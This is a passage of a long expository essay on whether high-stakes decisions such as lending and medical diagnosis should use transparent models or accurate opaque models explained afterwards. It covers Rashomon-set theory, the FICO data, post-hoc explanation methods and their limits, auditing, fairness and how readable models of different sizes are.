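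The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a simple model is always close by. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of the class, even a large Rashomon set may contain none of them. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets that people use in practice.

Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because trees can approximate any function and any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may be far too large to read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite an approximation result for functions made of $N$ constant pieces, as a tree's predictions are. With $d$ features, it guarantees an error proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes $2^d$ times as many pieces, or about 1,000 times as many with ten features. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a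 small tree may do much better when only a few features matter, but it does not guarantee that every good network has a readable tree close to it.

The assumption also seems to conflict with Rudin's criticism of explanations, because if every accurate network had a small tree close to it, that tree would be a faithful surrogate. Noise removes much of the conflict. Suppose a tree disagrees with a network about 10% of applicants, all of them borderline cases for whom the network is right 55% of the time. The tree is right about the other 45% of these cases, so its overall accuracy is only one percentage point lower. It could replace the network with little loss of accuracy, even though it would explain the network poorly. Rudin and colleagues similarly expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when copying an existing model, but not when predicting noisy outcomes directly.

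Another theorem by Semenova and colleagues replaces the closeness assumption with the assumption that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to give a 99% probability that the best simple model performs about as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models. The researchers admit that real point scores and small trees are not random samples, but the theorem shows why the share of good models matters.

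### How noise raises the share of good models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why this share is often large. Noise here means randomness in the outcome that the features cannot predict. For example, two borrowers with identical applications may fare differently because one loses a job.

Their argument starts with the variance of the loss. A model that is wrong about 10% of cases has a loss of 1 on those cases and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the model's error rises to 26% and the variance to about 0.19.

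Higher variance makes the training error a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between the two. Its main term is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the highest variance among the good models and $n$ is the number of training cases. Increasing the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 makes this term about 45% larger.

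An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice that the complex ones overfit and will restrict the class, for instance by allowing only shallower trees. This raises the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in the class that are good, because each extra level of questions hugely increases the number of possible trees, and most of the new ones are bad. By the packing argument, the simpler class may contain even simpler models that are just as good.

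Semenova and colleagues prove that the share rises for full trees of a fixed depth under two main conditions. In every leaf of every good tree, correctly classified cases must outnumber misclassified ones by at least $\theta$ times the size of the dataset. There must also be enough uninformative features that no tree using only those features is good. If $\theta$ is 0.01, no tree with more than 100 leaves can meet the first condition, so the result applies only to fairly small trees.

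The argument is weakest on how the analyst deals with overfitting. The analyst could restrict the model class, but could instead average many trees, as a random forest does, which reduces variance and produces an opaque model. A simpler model is not necessarily readable either. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real datasets, boosted ensembles with fewer trees did better on held-out data, but an ensemble of 50 trees is hardly more readable than one of 300. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

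### The FICO data and Hoadley's scorecard

In 2018 FICO and several partners released a set of credit histories with 23 features for a competition. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues report how accurately various models predict default on these data:

| Model | Type | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | opaque | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
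| Eight-layer neural network | opaque | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees | opaque | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | opaque | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Single tree with seven leaves | transparent | about 72% |
| Additive model with 11 features | transparent | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
| Logistic regression | transparent | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive model | transparent | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

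The two-layer model scores the borrower on each group of related features, such as past delinquencies, and then combines these scores. An additive model from Rudin's team won one of the competition's prizes. The optimal tree algorithm GOSDT found the seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds.

Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between test samples, so the table gives no clear ranking, and the transparent models' small lead may be due to chance. But requiring a readable model reduced accuracy little, if at all, on these data. The tree can produce at most seven different probabilities, so a lender who used it to rank thousands of applicants would get many ties, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. The 11-feature additive model avoids this problem, and its AUC of 0.790 is almost the same as the boosted trees' 0.789. One of the features is itself an external estimate of the borrower's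 risk, which may have made the task easier for simple models.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the same company when it was called Fair, Isaac, had seen a similar result about two decades earlier. He described it in a comment on Breiman's 2001 article, and Rudin quotes the comment at length. All of Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on the test sample. He then tried to capture interactions by making small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, but nothing improved on the single scorecard, which he nicknamed the Fat Scorecard. This scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data.

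Breiman replied that the Fair, Isaac algorithm was an exception, while Rudin believes it is the norm. Hoadley's result can't show who is right, because it comes from one company's data and a network that is tiny by current standards.

### Listing every good tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, found every good sparse tree for several real datasets. Their program, TreeFARMS, first runs GOSDT to find the best score and sets a limit slightly above it (lower scores are better). It then repeats the search, discarding only trees certain to exceed the limit. The remaining trees form the Rashomon set. Many of them have the same score, so the program stores them in groups to save memory.

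On the Monk 2 test problem, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while a method that samples trees from a Bayesian model found 488 distinct ones in the same time. On the COMPAS data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, about a trillion trees score within 15% of the best.

The choice is narrower than these numbers suggest. If the best tree scores 0.30, a margin of 15% includes trees that score up to 0.345, and these may be noticeably less accurate. Trees that make the same splits in a different order also count separately, even if their predictions are identical. Xin and colleagues measure the margin from the best sparse tree, not from the best model of any kind, so even a trillion good trees would be little help if a boosted ensemble were much more accurate than all of them.

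The full list is still useful because a bank could search it for trees in which more debt never improves an applicant's chances, or for the tree that treats two groups most equally. The list also helps when the data change. Suppose the best tree scores 0.30 and the bank removes 1% of its records because they are invalid. Xin and colleagues prove that the best tree for the remaining records is already on the list if the margin is at least 2 × 0.01/0.30, or about 6.7%.

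### Existence is not enough

A bank may know that an accurate, readable model probably exists but still be unable to find it. For example, exact searches for the best decision tree are practical only for shallow trees. Rudin concedes that building readable models takes more computing and expertise than training opaque ones, and that many organisations lack analysts with the right training. But she argues that for high-stakes decisions, the extra work costs less than a flawed model.

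Semenova and colleagues recommend starting with several standard methods, including opaque ones. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a readable model is worth searching for. The standard methods' accuracy also gives that search a target. If the search falls short, a completed exact search, such as GOSDT's for trees or RiskSLIM's for point scores, can rule out the possibility that the algorithm missed a better model.

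### Choosing among equally good models

If the search succeeds, the bank may have too many models to choose from. Rudin and colleagues measured how heavily several models of the FICO data rely on each feature by shuffling that feature's values among borrowers and recording how much the loss rose. Shuffling the share of revolving credit in use, such as credit card balances relative to their limits, raised the loss by 23% for the logistic regression, 3% for the boosted trees and nothing for the two-layer additive model. (The additive model may get similar information from related features.) A borrower refused by the logistic regression might therefore be told that high card balances were the reason, while an equally accurate model would lead to a different reason or an approval.

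This weakens the claim that transparent models let people contest decisions. The borrower can check that the bank applied its model correctly, but the model's accuracy does not justify choosing it over the alternatives. Noise can make the problem worse, because the same noise that helps simple models compete also leaves more room for them to contradict each other. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often good models' predictions differ on average. With a margin of one percentage point, the limit is 13% of cases if the best model has an error of 5%, but 43% if its error is 28%. Actual disagreement may be much lower.

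Rudin sees the wide choice of models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that best fits their knowledge without losing accuracy. This works well when they know something that the data do not show, such as the danger of asthma to pneumonia patients. But a bank could pick the model that suits its own interests, and an expert could pick one that confirms a prejudice. Opaque models involve a similar choice, but people are less likely to notice it. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random parts of training, greatly altered how a model behaved. With transparent models, a regulator could at least compare the alternatives and ask the bank to defend its choice.

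### A prediction about noisy data

In 2025 Rudin made the much stronger claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't", although they dominate computer vision and language processing, where the right answer is rarely a matter of chance.

The theorems do not prove this. Noise limits the accuracy of every model, but a simple model may still fall well short of that limit. Suppose we plot borrowers by income and debt on a chessboard, and they are spread evenly over its 64 squares. Borrowers on white squares have a 70% chance of repaying, and those on black squares have a 30% chance. No model can be more than 70% accurate. A seven-leaf decision tree cannot exceed about 52%, whereas a neural network trained on enough data could come close to 70%.

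Real lending data are unlikely to look like a chessboard, but the amount of data matters for ordinary patterns too. Having 100 times as many cases makes the main term in the noise argument's bound ten times smaller, so an analyst with a very large dataset has less reason to restrict the class of models. Pretraining on other tables, as tabular foundation models do, might have a similar effect. Rudin's claim is therefore a prediction that would fail if networks regularly beat the best transparent models on noisy tables by more than the variation between test samples.

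## The case for using the most accurate model and explaining it afterwards

A bank loses little by choosing a readable model that is as accurate as the best opaque one. The choice is harder when the readable model is less accurate. Suppose the best opaque model classifies 81% of loan applicants correctly and the best readable one 80%. With 100,000 applicants a year, a bank using the readable model would make 1,000 more mistakes, refusing some people who would have repaid and lending to others who will default. In medicine, such differences can lead to deaths. Among 1,000 people with an early cancer, a screening model that finds 85% of cases misses 150 people, and one that finds 80% misses 200.

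People who put accuracy first want the bank and the hospital to use the more accurate model, test it thoroughly, and explain its decisions with a separate method when someone needs an explanation. Breiman gave similar advice in 2001.

### Relying on a model without understanding it

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) credits the philosopher Alex John London with first making this argument for medicine, in 2019. Medicine, like deep learning, often produces tools that work before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still cannot fully explain how lithium stabilises mood. Good evidence that the drugs worked was enough to justify prescribing them. London concludes that regulators should judge a medical model by the same standard as a drug, preferably with randomised trials, and that opacity is not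 a problem in a model that passes.

Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong.

On this view, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was correct as a prediction of who would die under the usual care. The danger lay in using it to decide who could safely stay at home. A trial of the model for that purpose might have exposed the problem without anyone reading a curve, though perhaps only after some patients had been harmed.

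Grote thinks the comparison with drugs is flawed. A drug that works in a well-designed trial usually works in other hospitals too, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city if the staff use different cameras, label data differently or treat different patients. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, then could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Several models that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers, image edges and the position of patients' shoulders. A doctor who knows only that a model is reliable on average also cannot tell when to overrule it, and so may defer to it.

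These objections support more testing as much as they support readable models. Grote accepts that such changes threaten any statistical model and that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. A hospital can test a model on its own patients before using it and keep checking the results afterwards. But a doctor who can see that a model relies on shoulder position can reject it before any test.

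London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no firm assurance that patients gain something in return. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. A model cannot save lives if doctors ignore it, and a hospital could find out whether they would by trying both models.

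Grote holds that opacity is a problem only where it prevents someone from achieving a purpose. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, while an engineer wants to find faults. Neither needs to know everything the model computes, so an explanation can leave out most of it and still give them what they need.

### How the tools treat the decision boundary

Suppose the bank's opaque model makes the same decisions as the small loan tree from earlier, but nobody at the bank knows this. It approves anyone with a debt under $5,000, and anyone with an income of at least $50,000 and a debt under $30,000. It refuses an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000. The bank can run the model on as many made-up applications as it likes, which is how most explanation tools work.

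A counterfactual explanation is the nearest point on the other side of the boundary. If $c(x)$ is the model's answer for case $x$, the tool looks for the smallest change $v$ that alters the answer for the applicant $x_0$:

$$\min_v \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x_0 + v) \neq c(x_0)$$

If a thousand dollars of income counts the same as a thousand of debt, the smallest change is to reduce the debt to just under 5. The alternative, an income of 50, requires a change about twice as large.

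LIME fits a straight line near the case. It creates made-up applicants $z_i$, runs the model $f$ on them, and chooses the linear formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,[f(z_i) - g(z_i)]^2$$

where the weight $\pi(z_i)$ is larger for points closer to the applicant. The result depends on what counts as close. If the tool looks only at incomes and debts within 4 thousand of the applicant's, the model refuses everyone and both features get a weight of zero. Within 7 thousand, some of the debts are under 5 but no income reaches 50, so only debt gets a weight. Within 15 thousand, both features matter.

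SHAP starts instead from the average prediction for all applicants and divides the difference between that and the applicant's prediction among the features. Suppose income and debt are independent, half of applicants have an income of at least 50, 20% have a debt under 5, and 50% have a debt between 5 and 30. The model then approves 45% of applicants. If we fix income at 40 and let debt vary as it does in the population, the approval rate is 20%. If we fix debt at 10 and let income vary, it is 50%. If we fix both, it is zero.

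When income comes first, it lowers the rate by 25 points and debt lowers it by another 20. When debt comes first, it raises the rate by 5 points and income then lowers it by 50. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the possible orders, which gives −37.5 points for income and −7.5 for debt. These add up to −45, the whole difference from the average rate. More features mean more orders, so practical tools usually estimate each feature's average effect.

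An anchor describes a box around a case, and the model gives nearly every case inside the box the same answer. The rule "income under 50" applies to 50% of applicants (its coverage), and the model gives 80% of those the same answer as this applicant (its precision). Adding "and debt of at least 5" lowers the coverage to 40% but raises the precision to 100%.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original model across all inputs instead of near one case. In this example, a tree with four leaves would have a fidelity of 100%, meaning it would match all of the original model's predictions. This is rarely possible with a real network.

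### When explanations disagree

All of these explanations are correct, but they would give the applicant different impressions. The SHAP values suggest that income was five times as important as debt, while the counterfactual suggests paying off debt. These don't conflict in this example, because SHAP compares the applicant with the whole population, while the counterfactual gives the smallest change that would lead to approval. An applicant who took the SHAP values as advice would try to raise their income, which is harder than paying off the debt.

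Explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed for the study had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Practitioners then have little evidence about which method to trust. A bank could also choose whichever explanation looked best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, so that its developer can control how much the methods disagree. This makes the explanations more consistent, but two methods that agree can still mislead in the same way. A simpler solution is to decide in advance what the explanation is for. If the law requires the bank to tell applicants what would have changed the decision, the bank needs a counterfactual explanation,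 because SHAP does not provide that information.

### Explanations that rule nothing out

A single correct explanation may also reveal very little about the model, because it gives the model's answer at only one point. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that a debt of 4 would have led to approval. The applicant will probably assume that a debt of 3 would too, but the approved region around that point could be extremely small.

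Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this concern into a mathematical definition. The applicant knows what kind of model the bank uses, such as a tree, and what it decided in one case. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the models that fit this knowledge, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also fit the explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other applicants and list every pattern of predictions that each set of models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it shortens the list:

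$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

This is a low bar, since ruling out a single pattern is enough. Yet the common methods often fail to meet it:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the score's slope at the case) | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
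| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Box with a precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Box with a precision of 100% | – | the model is a tree of any depth |
| True nearest counterfactual | – | the model is a tree of any depth or a continuous function |

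The proofs rely on the flexibility of large models. A tree of unlimited depth can have arbitrarily small leaves, so someone could alter it in a few tiny regions until it matched any given SHAP values, without changing its answers for the sampled applicants. This works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting them from a thousand applicants does not help. It even works for additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP gives the height of each curve at the applicant's own values, but an unrestricted curve could jump to any other height right next to them. A plot of the whole curve would show any such jumps.

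The last two rows of the table are more encouraging. A perfect box shows the answer throughout a region, and a true nearest counterfactual guarantees that every closer point gets the same answer as the applicant. But both are similar to explanations that Barceló et al. and Bassan et al. proved hard to compute for networks and tree ensembles. Practical tools search for a nearby point of the other class without proving that it is the nearest.

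Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that the definition requires certainty. A bank's network is unlikely to have an invisibly thin band of approvals at a debt of exactly 4. The bank can also check by running the model on 1,000 made-up applicants with an income of about 40 and debts between 0 and 5. If the model approves them all, the applicant has good statistical evidence about nearby cases, although such evidence does not count under the definition. Günther and colleagues leave these high-probability arguments to future work. They say their results do not make explanations useless, particularly for exploring data and finding bugs. For high-stakes uses, they suggest giving people extra information along with the explanation, such as a limit on how quickly the model's score can change.

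This narrows the disagreement between the two sides. An explanation is more informative when the reader knows that the model is simple in some respect, such as having a guaranteed limit on its slope, but a network with that limit can still have far too many parameters to read.

### What an outsider can check

The bank can rerun its model, but customers and campaign groups usually cannot, and they may have reason to distrust an explanation from a company that wants its decisions to look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many decisions outsiders would have to collect to check the explanations.

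A local explanation can be treated as a region around a case together with a simple model that should agree with the real one inside that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and the simple model always gives the same answer. For LIME or a gradient, the region is a small neighbourhood and the simple model is linear. An auditor picks a tolerance, such as 10%, and counts an explanation as bad if the simple model disagrees with the real one on at least that share of the region. The auditor wants to estimate the proportion of explanations that are bad, but cannot choose the cases and sees only a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations.

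To check a region, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside it. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With fewer cases, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. If each region contains one applicant in a million and a campaign group collects 10,000 decisions, the chance that a given applicant shares a region with anyone else in the collection is about 1%.

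Regions can be much smaller than that when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the middle one has a different label from the other two. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball is either wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 30 features, that limit is about one case in 69 trillion.

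Short rules on ordinary tables are easier to audit. The anchor "income under 50 and debt of at least 5" applies to 40% of applicants, so a sample of 1,000 decisions would include about 400 that test it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that outsiders can audit anchors on tables with few features. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because SHAP values do not come with a region in which they are supposed to hold. Even a successful audit shows only that the explanations match the model locally, and they could still mislead in other ways.

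An auditor with access to the model can mostly avoid this barrier by generating as many cases inside a region as necessary. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend appointing a third party with this access. This is a workable answer for supporters of opaque models, but the public has to trust the auditor. If the bank published a point score instead, every applicant could check their own decision by hand.

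### An opaque core with a readable last step

Some researchers try to keep most of a large model's accuracy while making its final calculation readable. The explanation then describes a calculation that produced the prediction, although that calculation depends on earlier steps that remain opaque.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, introduce KernelICL, which is built on the tabular foundation model TabICL. TabICL turns each row of a table into 512 numbers, called an embedding, and passes the new applicant's embedding to a small network that makes the prediction. KernelICL replaces this last network with a weighted average of past outcomes:

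$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h(x), h(x_i))}{\sum_j K(h(x), h(x_j))}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the applicant's embedding after a further learned transformation, $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ repaid and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is a fixed formula that measures how similar two embeddings are. One version uses $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the embeddings and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as $d$ grows. If three past borrowers had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the third defaulted, the predicted probability of repayment would be 0.8.

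KernelICL's best version had an average accuracy of 82.88% on 55 datasets, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for the usual TabICL ensemble. When Miftachov and colleagues retrained TabICL in the same way as KernelICL but kept an opaque last step, it scored 82.91%, so making that step readable lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

The best version is hard to read because its weights were spread about as widely as if 29% of the training rows had equal weight. For a bank with 10,000 past borrowers, that would be about 2,900 people. A version that uses only the five nearest borrowers is easy to inspect, but its accuracy fell to 81.28%. The embedding also remains opaque, so a loan officer can see which past borrowers determined the prediction but not why the model considers them similar. On a diabetes dataset, patients whom the model treated as similar had especially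 similar glucose levels and body mass index, both established risk factors. This is reassuring, but it is itself a post-hoc explanation of the embedding.

A doctor who is used to comparing patients might find five similar cases very useful, but a refused applicant would learn less from them because they do not show what to change. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) instead gives each applicant a linear formula with one weight per feature.

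The TICL³ method first fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new applicant, it uses the foundation model's embeddings to find the 400 most similar past cases, then fits a second linear model to the errors the first model makes on those cases. It adds the two models' weights and predicts with the sum. If the weight on debt is −0.02 and the applicant's debt is 10 above average, debt lowers the score by exactly 0.2.

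In 386 tests on collections of public datasets, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2. TICL³ beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, in 266 of the tests. Eisenberg and colleagues limited each training set to 1,600 rows, so the results may not carry over to large tables. They also tested two versions of KernelICL with fixed settings. On each collection, the better version was 0.5 to 4.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. For most collections, this gap was larger than in the original tests of KernelICL.

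The formula does not show how the features affected the embedding, the selection of the 400 cases or the weights fitted to them. A feature with a weight of zero can still influence the prediction by changing which past cases the method selects. If the applicant pays off some debt, the method may select different cases and fit a different formula, so the weight of −0.02 is not a reliable guide to the new score. The exact local formulas inside a ReLU network have a similar weakness.

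One experiment by Eisenberg and colleagues favours explaining afterwards. They used four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined each label, and measured how well different methods identified those features. LIME, applied to the opaque model TabICLv2, had an average F1 of about 0.71, compared with 0.54 for TICL³. They do not regard the two as direct competitors, because LIME's weights make no predictions. But someone looking for the features that matter in the world, such as genes involved in a disease, might learn more from the opaque model and its approximate explanation.

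The third design, *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), starts with an ordinary neural network. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers have also used to extract cleaner features from language models, breaks the network's last hidden layer into a larger set of features, ideally with only a few active at once. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. A separate program then finds the training cases that activate each feature most strongly and searches for a short rule that describes them, such as "capital gain above 34,569" in a dataset about people's incomes.

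XNNTab had a higher F1 than logistic regression and single decision trees on nearly all of the seven datasets. It was close to boosted trees on most of them, but on a forest-type dataset it scored 0.878 and boosted trees scored 0.942. Elhadri and colleagues did not compare it with additive models such as EBMs, which would have been a harder test.

Its last step is the least readable of the three, because the rules only approximate the internal features. The capital gain rule covers 73% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and another rule in the same dataset covers only 24%. The program finds no rule for some features that the network still uses. The rules are short, averaging between two and three conditions, but the number of active features per prediction ranges from about 3 on a spam dataset to 115 on the forest data. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc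 and that so many features make the model harder to interpret.

### Gaming and copying a published rule

Supporters of opaque models also argue that transparency can help people game a model. If a bank publishes the rule that it approves anyone with a debt under 5, an applicant can move a loan into a relative's name for a week to qualify. The applicant gets the money but is no more likely to repay it. If enough people do this, low debt stops predicting repayment and the rule becomes less accurate.

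The damage from gaming depends on the feature. An applicant cannot easily fake ten years of on-time payments, and someone who pays off a debt has probably become a safer borrower. An opaque model with good explanations can be gamed too. If the bank tells refused applicants that a debt under 5 would have changed the decision, they will soon tell each other. The bank can prevent gaming by keeping its reasons secret, but then it cannot promise to explain its decisions.

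A company that spends millions on a model may also not want to publish it, because others could copy it. A point score that fits on one page is especially easy to copy. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect strong resistance to any requirement to publish models that are valuable intellectual property. But a readable model does not have to be public. The bank could show it to its own staff and to a regulator, much as the EU's highest court allows companies to disclose trade secrets to a regulator or court instead of to the customer.

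A model that gives detailed answers is also hard to keep secret. If the bank uses a logistic regression with 30 features and tells applicants their exact probabilities, a rival needs only 31 suitably varied applications to solve for all 30 weights and the constant. Copying an opaque model takes many more applications, but a rival with enough of its answers can train a surrogate.

### Simplicity and disadvantaged groups

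One objection to simple models is that they can be less fair than complex ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that, under certain assumptions, any simple model has a more complex alternative that is more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group.

They assume that a person's true chance of success depends only on the features, so group membership adds no information once the features are known. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that its share of the people with a given combination of features shrinks as the combination gets better. The decision-maker has a fixed number of places and fills them in order of predicted success. A simple model sorts people into boxes by fixing some features and ignoring others, as a small decision tree does, and predicts the average true chance of success in a box for everyone in it. At least one box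 must contain people whose true chances differ.

Suppose a bank has 200 applicants and can make 100 loans. People with a long job history repay 90% of the time and the rest 60%. The advantaged group has 80 people with a long history and 20 without, and the disadvantaged group has 40 with and 60 without. Four possible policies have these expected results:

| Policy | Loans repaid | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
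|---|---|---|
| Ignore job history and choose at random | 78 | 50 |
| Ignore job history but prefer the advantaged group | 84 | 0 |
| First approve disadvantaged applicants with a long history, then choose at random | 81 | 62.5 |
| Approve only people with a long history | 90 | 33.3 |

The first policy corresponds to a simple model that puts everyone in one box. The third is better for both the bank and the disadvantaged group. The second illustrates another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results: simplifying a model creates a reason to discriminate. When the bank ignores job history, group membership becomes a useful substitute, and preferring the advantaged group raises repayments from 78 to 84. A bank that used job history would gain nothing from knowing the group.

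The theorem is a weaker argument for opaque models than it first appears, because it guarantees only that some better model exists. The most accurate model may not be better for the disadvantaged group. In this example, the most accurate policy, the fourth, gives that group fewer loans than the simple model does. The policy that improves on the simple model in both respects treats people with the same job history differently depending on their group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

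The assumptions also limit how widely the theorem applies. It assumes the true average for each box is known, but a real bank has to estimate these averages, and a complex model can estimate them poorly for a small group with few past borrowers. The definition of simplicity fits trees and short rule lists, but not an additive model that uses every feature and gives nearly every applicant a different score. The incentive to discriminate comes from missing information rather than from the model being readable, so a bank using a neural network trained on a table without job histories would have the same incentive to use group membership. In a small tree, a regulator could at least see a split on group membership.

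## The case that readability depends on the reader and the size of the model

Lipton and others who share the last of the three positions on Breiman's dilemma think that whether a person can follow a model depends on its size, what its features mean, who is reading it and what that reader wants to do. A regulator could see a split on group membership in a tree with four leaves, but might well miss it in a tree with a thousand. Researchers usually call both trees transparent, which Lipton and the others think is a mistake.

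### Large trees and small networks

People can work through only a limited number of steps in a reasonable time, whatever the type of model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton therefore concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

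The two-unit network from earlier, for example, gives a positive answer when $x_1 + x_2$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. A reader needs some algebra to work this out from the parameters, but then knows everything the network does. A decision tree has to approximate both diagonal edges of this band with staircases. On the unit square it needs about 50 leaves to reach 1% error, and someone reading those 50 rules might never notice that they describe a band. The example favors the network, because the true boundary happens to suit weighted sums. With thirty features and a hundred units, the same algebra could produce thousands of formulas.

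A model's readability also depends on its features. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to predict as well as networks, which can work from nearly raw data. Lipton cites joint work on clinical measurements in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step) only with features that had no intuitive meaning. A weight of 0.3 on such a feature tells a doctor very little.

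Even a plainly named feature can have a confusing weight. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination could seem to raise the risk, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

### What a reader grasps in each kind of model

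Räz agrees that weights can be fragile in this way, but regards this as a problem with using the model to understand the world. A person can know exactly what a function computes without knowing whether it describes the world correctly. Räz asks what this narrower understanding of the function consists of, and finds that it differs between linear models and trees.

A reader can understand a linear model from the bottom up, because the formula separates the features and a given change in one has the same effect everywhere. A tree has to be read from the top down, starting with how it divides the whole space, because a reader cannot infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. Someone who knows that the loan tree refuses a debt of 10 at an income of 40 cannot tell from this what it does at an income of 60. Trees also have no natural size limit. A tree that keeps growing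 can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so someone has to decide when to stop.

Additive models extend the way people read linear models. The reader first sees from the formula which features contribute separately, then looks at each feature's curve. Räz compares additive models with MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), a method from 1991. MARS builds its predictions from pieces that are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, and it can multiply pieces to represent interactions. Its curves are simpler than those of most additive models, but its interactions can be more complicated. To choose the final model, MARS penalises both extra terms and extra thresholds, and no theory determines how to weigh one against the other.

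Räz concludes that a model becomes harder to read as it gets more input features, more parts, more complicated curves and more complex interactions. These four quantities do not combine into a single score. In a tree with three levels of questions, for example, the effect of one feature can depend on two others. Such interactions are usually hard to picture, yet most people can follow the tree.

This analysis supports Lipton only in part. Räz argues that taking several forms does not make interpretability ill-defined. Mathematicians prove theorems by very different methods and can still check whether each proof works. Räz also places deep neural networks at the unreadable end of all four scales. The largest trees may be harder to follow than the smallest networks, but banks and hospitals would want to use larger networks than these.

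### Counting leaves, rules and weights

Most research on transparent models counts leaves, rules or non-zero weights and treats a lower number as more readable, without involving any readers. For example, optimal tree methods penalize each leaf, and RiskSLIM penalizes each feature.

When two models differ greatly in size, counting the sentences needed to explain each one is enough to tell which is easier to read, without an experiment. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a tree for predicting household income that four sentences explain completely. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each with six levels and so up to 64 leaves, would need up to 32,000 sentences, one per leaf.

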